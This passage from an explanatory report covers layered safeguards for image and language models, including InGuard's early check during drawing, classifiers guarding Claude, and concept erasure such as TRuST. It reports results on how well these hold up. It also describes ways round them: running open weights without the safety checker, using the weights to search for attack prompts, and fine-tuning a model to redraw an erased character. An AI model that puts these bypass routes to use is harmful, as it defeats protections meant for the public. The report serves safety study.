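x + (1 − t)v.

For example, if one number in the picture is 0.2 at t = 0.4 and its predicted direction is 0.5, the estimate of its final value is 0.2 + (1 − 0.4) × 0.5 = 0.5. A classifier checks the estimated picture and stops the drawing if it finds forbidden content. This saves 50 to 56 percent of the drawing steps for those requests. On a combined measure of misses and false alarms, the early check scored at most 1.7 percentage points below a check on the finished picture.

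Wang and colleagues tested InGuard on 10,000 prompts, most of which a model had written from real pictures. They report a safety rate of 97.9 to 98.8 percent across the five generators, compared with 44 to 57 percent without safeguards. The safety rate is the share of requests that don't produce an unsafe picture, so a system that blocked every request would score 100 percent. On HunyuanImage-2.1, which had the lowest safety rate without safeguards, InGuard cut the share of requests that produced an unsafe picture from 55.7 to 2.1 percent.

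An ordinary prompt check followed by an ordinary picture check was nearly as safe as InGuard, at 97.0 to 98.8 percent. InGuard's main advantage was disturbing fewer harmless requests. It blocked or noticeably altered 2.6 to 4.5 percent of them, while the ordinary pair blocked 9.3 to 10.6 percent. Part of this difference may come from the different thresholds the two systems used. The measure also leaves out prompts that the study labelled risky but that would have produced safe pictures.

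When flagged prompts would have led to unsafe pictures, the adjustment alone made 30 to 68 percent of those pictures safe, depending on the generator. Much of the high safety rate must therefore come from blocking and from the check during drawing.

These are the developers' own results, on test prompts made by the same process as the training data. The prompts weren't disguised to get past a filter, and Wang and colleagues leave resistance to adversarial rewriting to future work. The test also counts descriptions of look-alike characters as harmless, so it doesn't show how InGuard would handle a prompt that tries to get Pondo by describing his raincoat.

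### Layers in commercial services

OpenAI's 2023 system card for the image generator DALL·E 3 describes blocklists, refusals and a check on finished pictures, used alongside automatic prompt rewriting.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a system built to protect the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which combines the model's own training to refuse with the probe and a separate classifier. The 0.05 percent figure comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, a trial that runs a new system on real traffic, normally without acting on its results. OpenAI has used a similar sequence, in which a fast classifier first picks out exchanges about biology, and a second one that needs more compute checks only those.

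These language-model filters cover only a few very serious harms. Anthropic's were trained on a weapons policy, so they would let through a request for a story about Pondo. Cunningham and colleagues say the filters affect the whole system's robustness more than the model they protect does, so they were willing to compare filters that guarded different Claude models.

Neither *T2I-RiskyPrompt* nor *InGuard* tests filters together with concept erasure. If the filters miss a description of Pondo, a generator with that concept erased might draw an ordinary otter instead. But if the developers erased only the name, the description could get past both the filters and the erasure, so adding erasure would help little against such prompts.

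### When anyone can download the model

When a company releases a model's weights, users can leave out most of these layers because the layers are separate components. For example, users can run Stable Diffusion without the safety checker that comes with it. They can also leave out InGuard and Anthropic's probe, which use the model's internal numbers but don't change its weights.

Adversarial training and unlearning still affect a downloaded copy of the model, but an attacker can study that copy and try any number of prompts in private. Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) argue in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* that developers should test unlearning against such an attacker even if they don't plan to release the model, because a breach or an insider may expose the weights, or someone may reconstruct the model.

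Their own erasure method, TRuST, finds the weights that most affect how well a picture matches the forbidden concept and changes only those. It repeats the search after every training step because the important weights shift as the model changes. In tests on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with nudity erased, two attacks that use the model's weights to search for prompts succeeded 0.27 and 1.18 percent of the time against TRuST, compared with 14.6 and 17.6 percent against MACE, one of the strongest earlier methods tested. These figures again come from TRuST's developers.

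In those two attacks, the attacker inspects the weights but doesn't change them. An attacker who has downloaded a model can also fine-tune it, which Mansi and colleagues treat as a separate threat. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests on language models, defences added after training did not withstand nearly as much harmful fine-tuning as filtered pretraining did.

If the Pondo company publishes its generator after erasing the otter from it, a user may not need a jailbreak prompt. The otter is popular, so fans will have posted many pictures of him, and the user can collect these and train the generator to draw him again.
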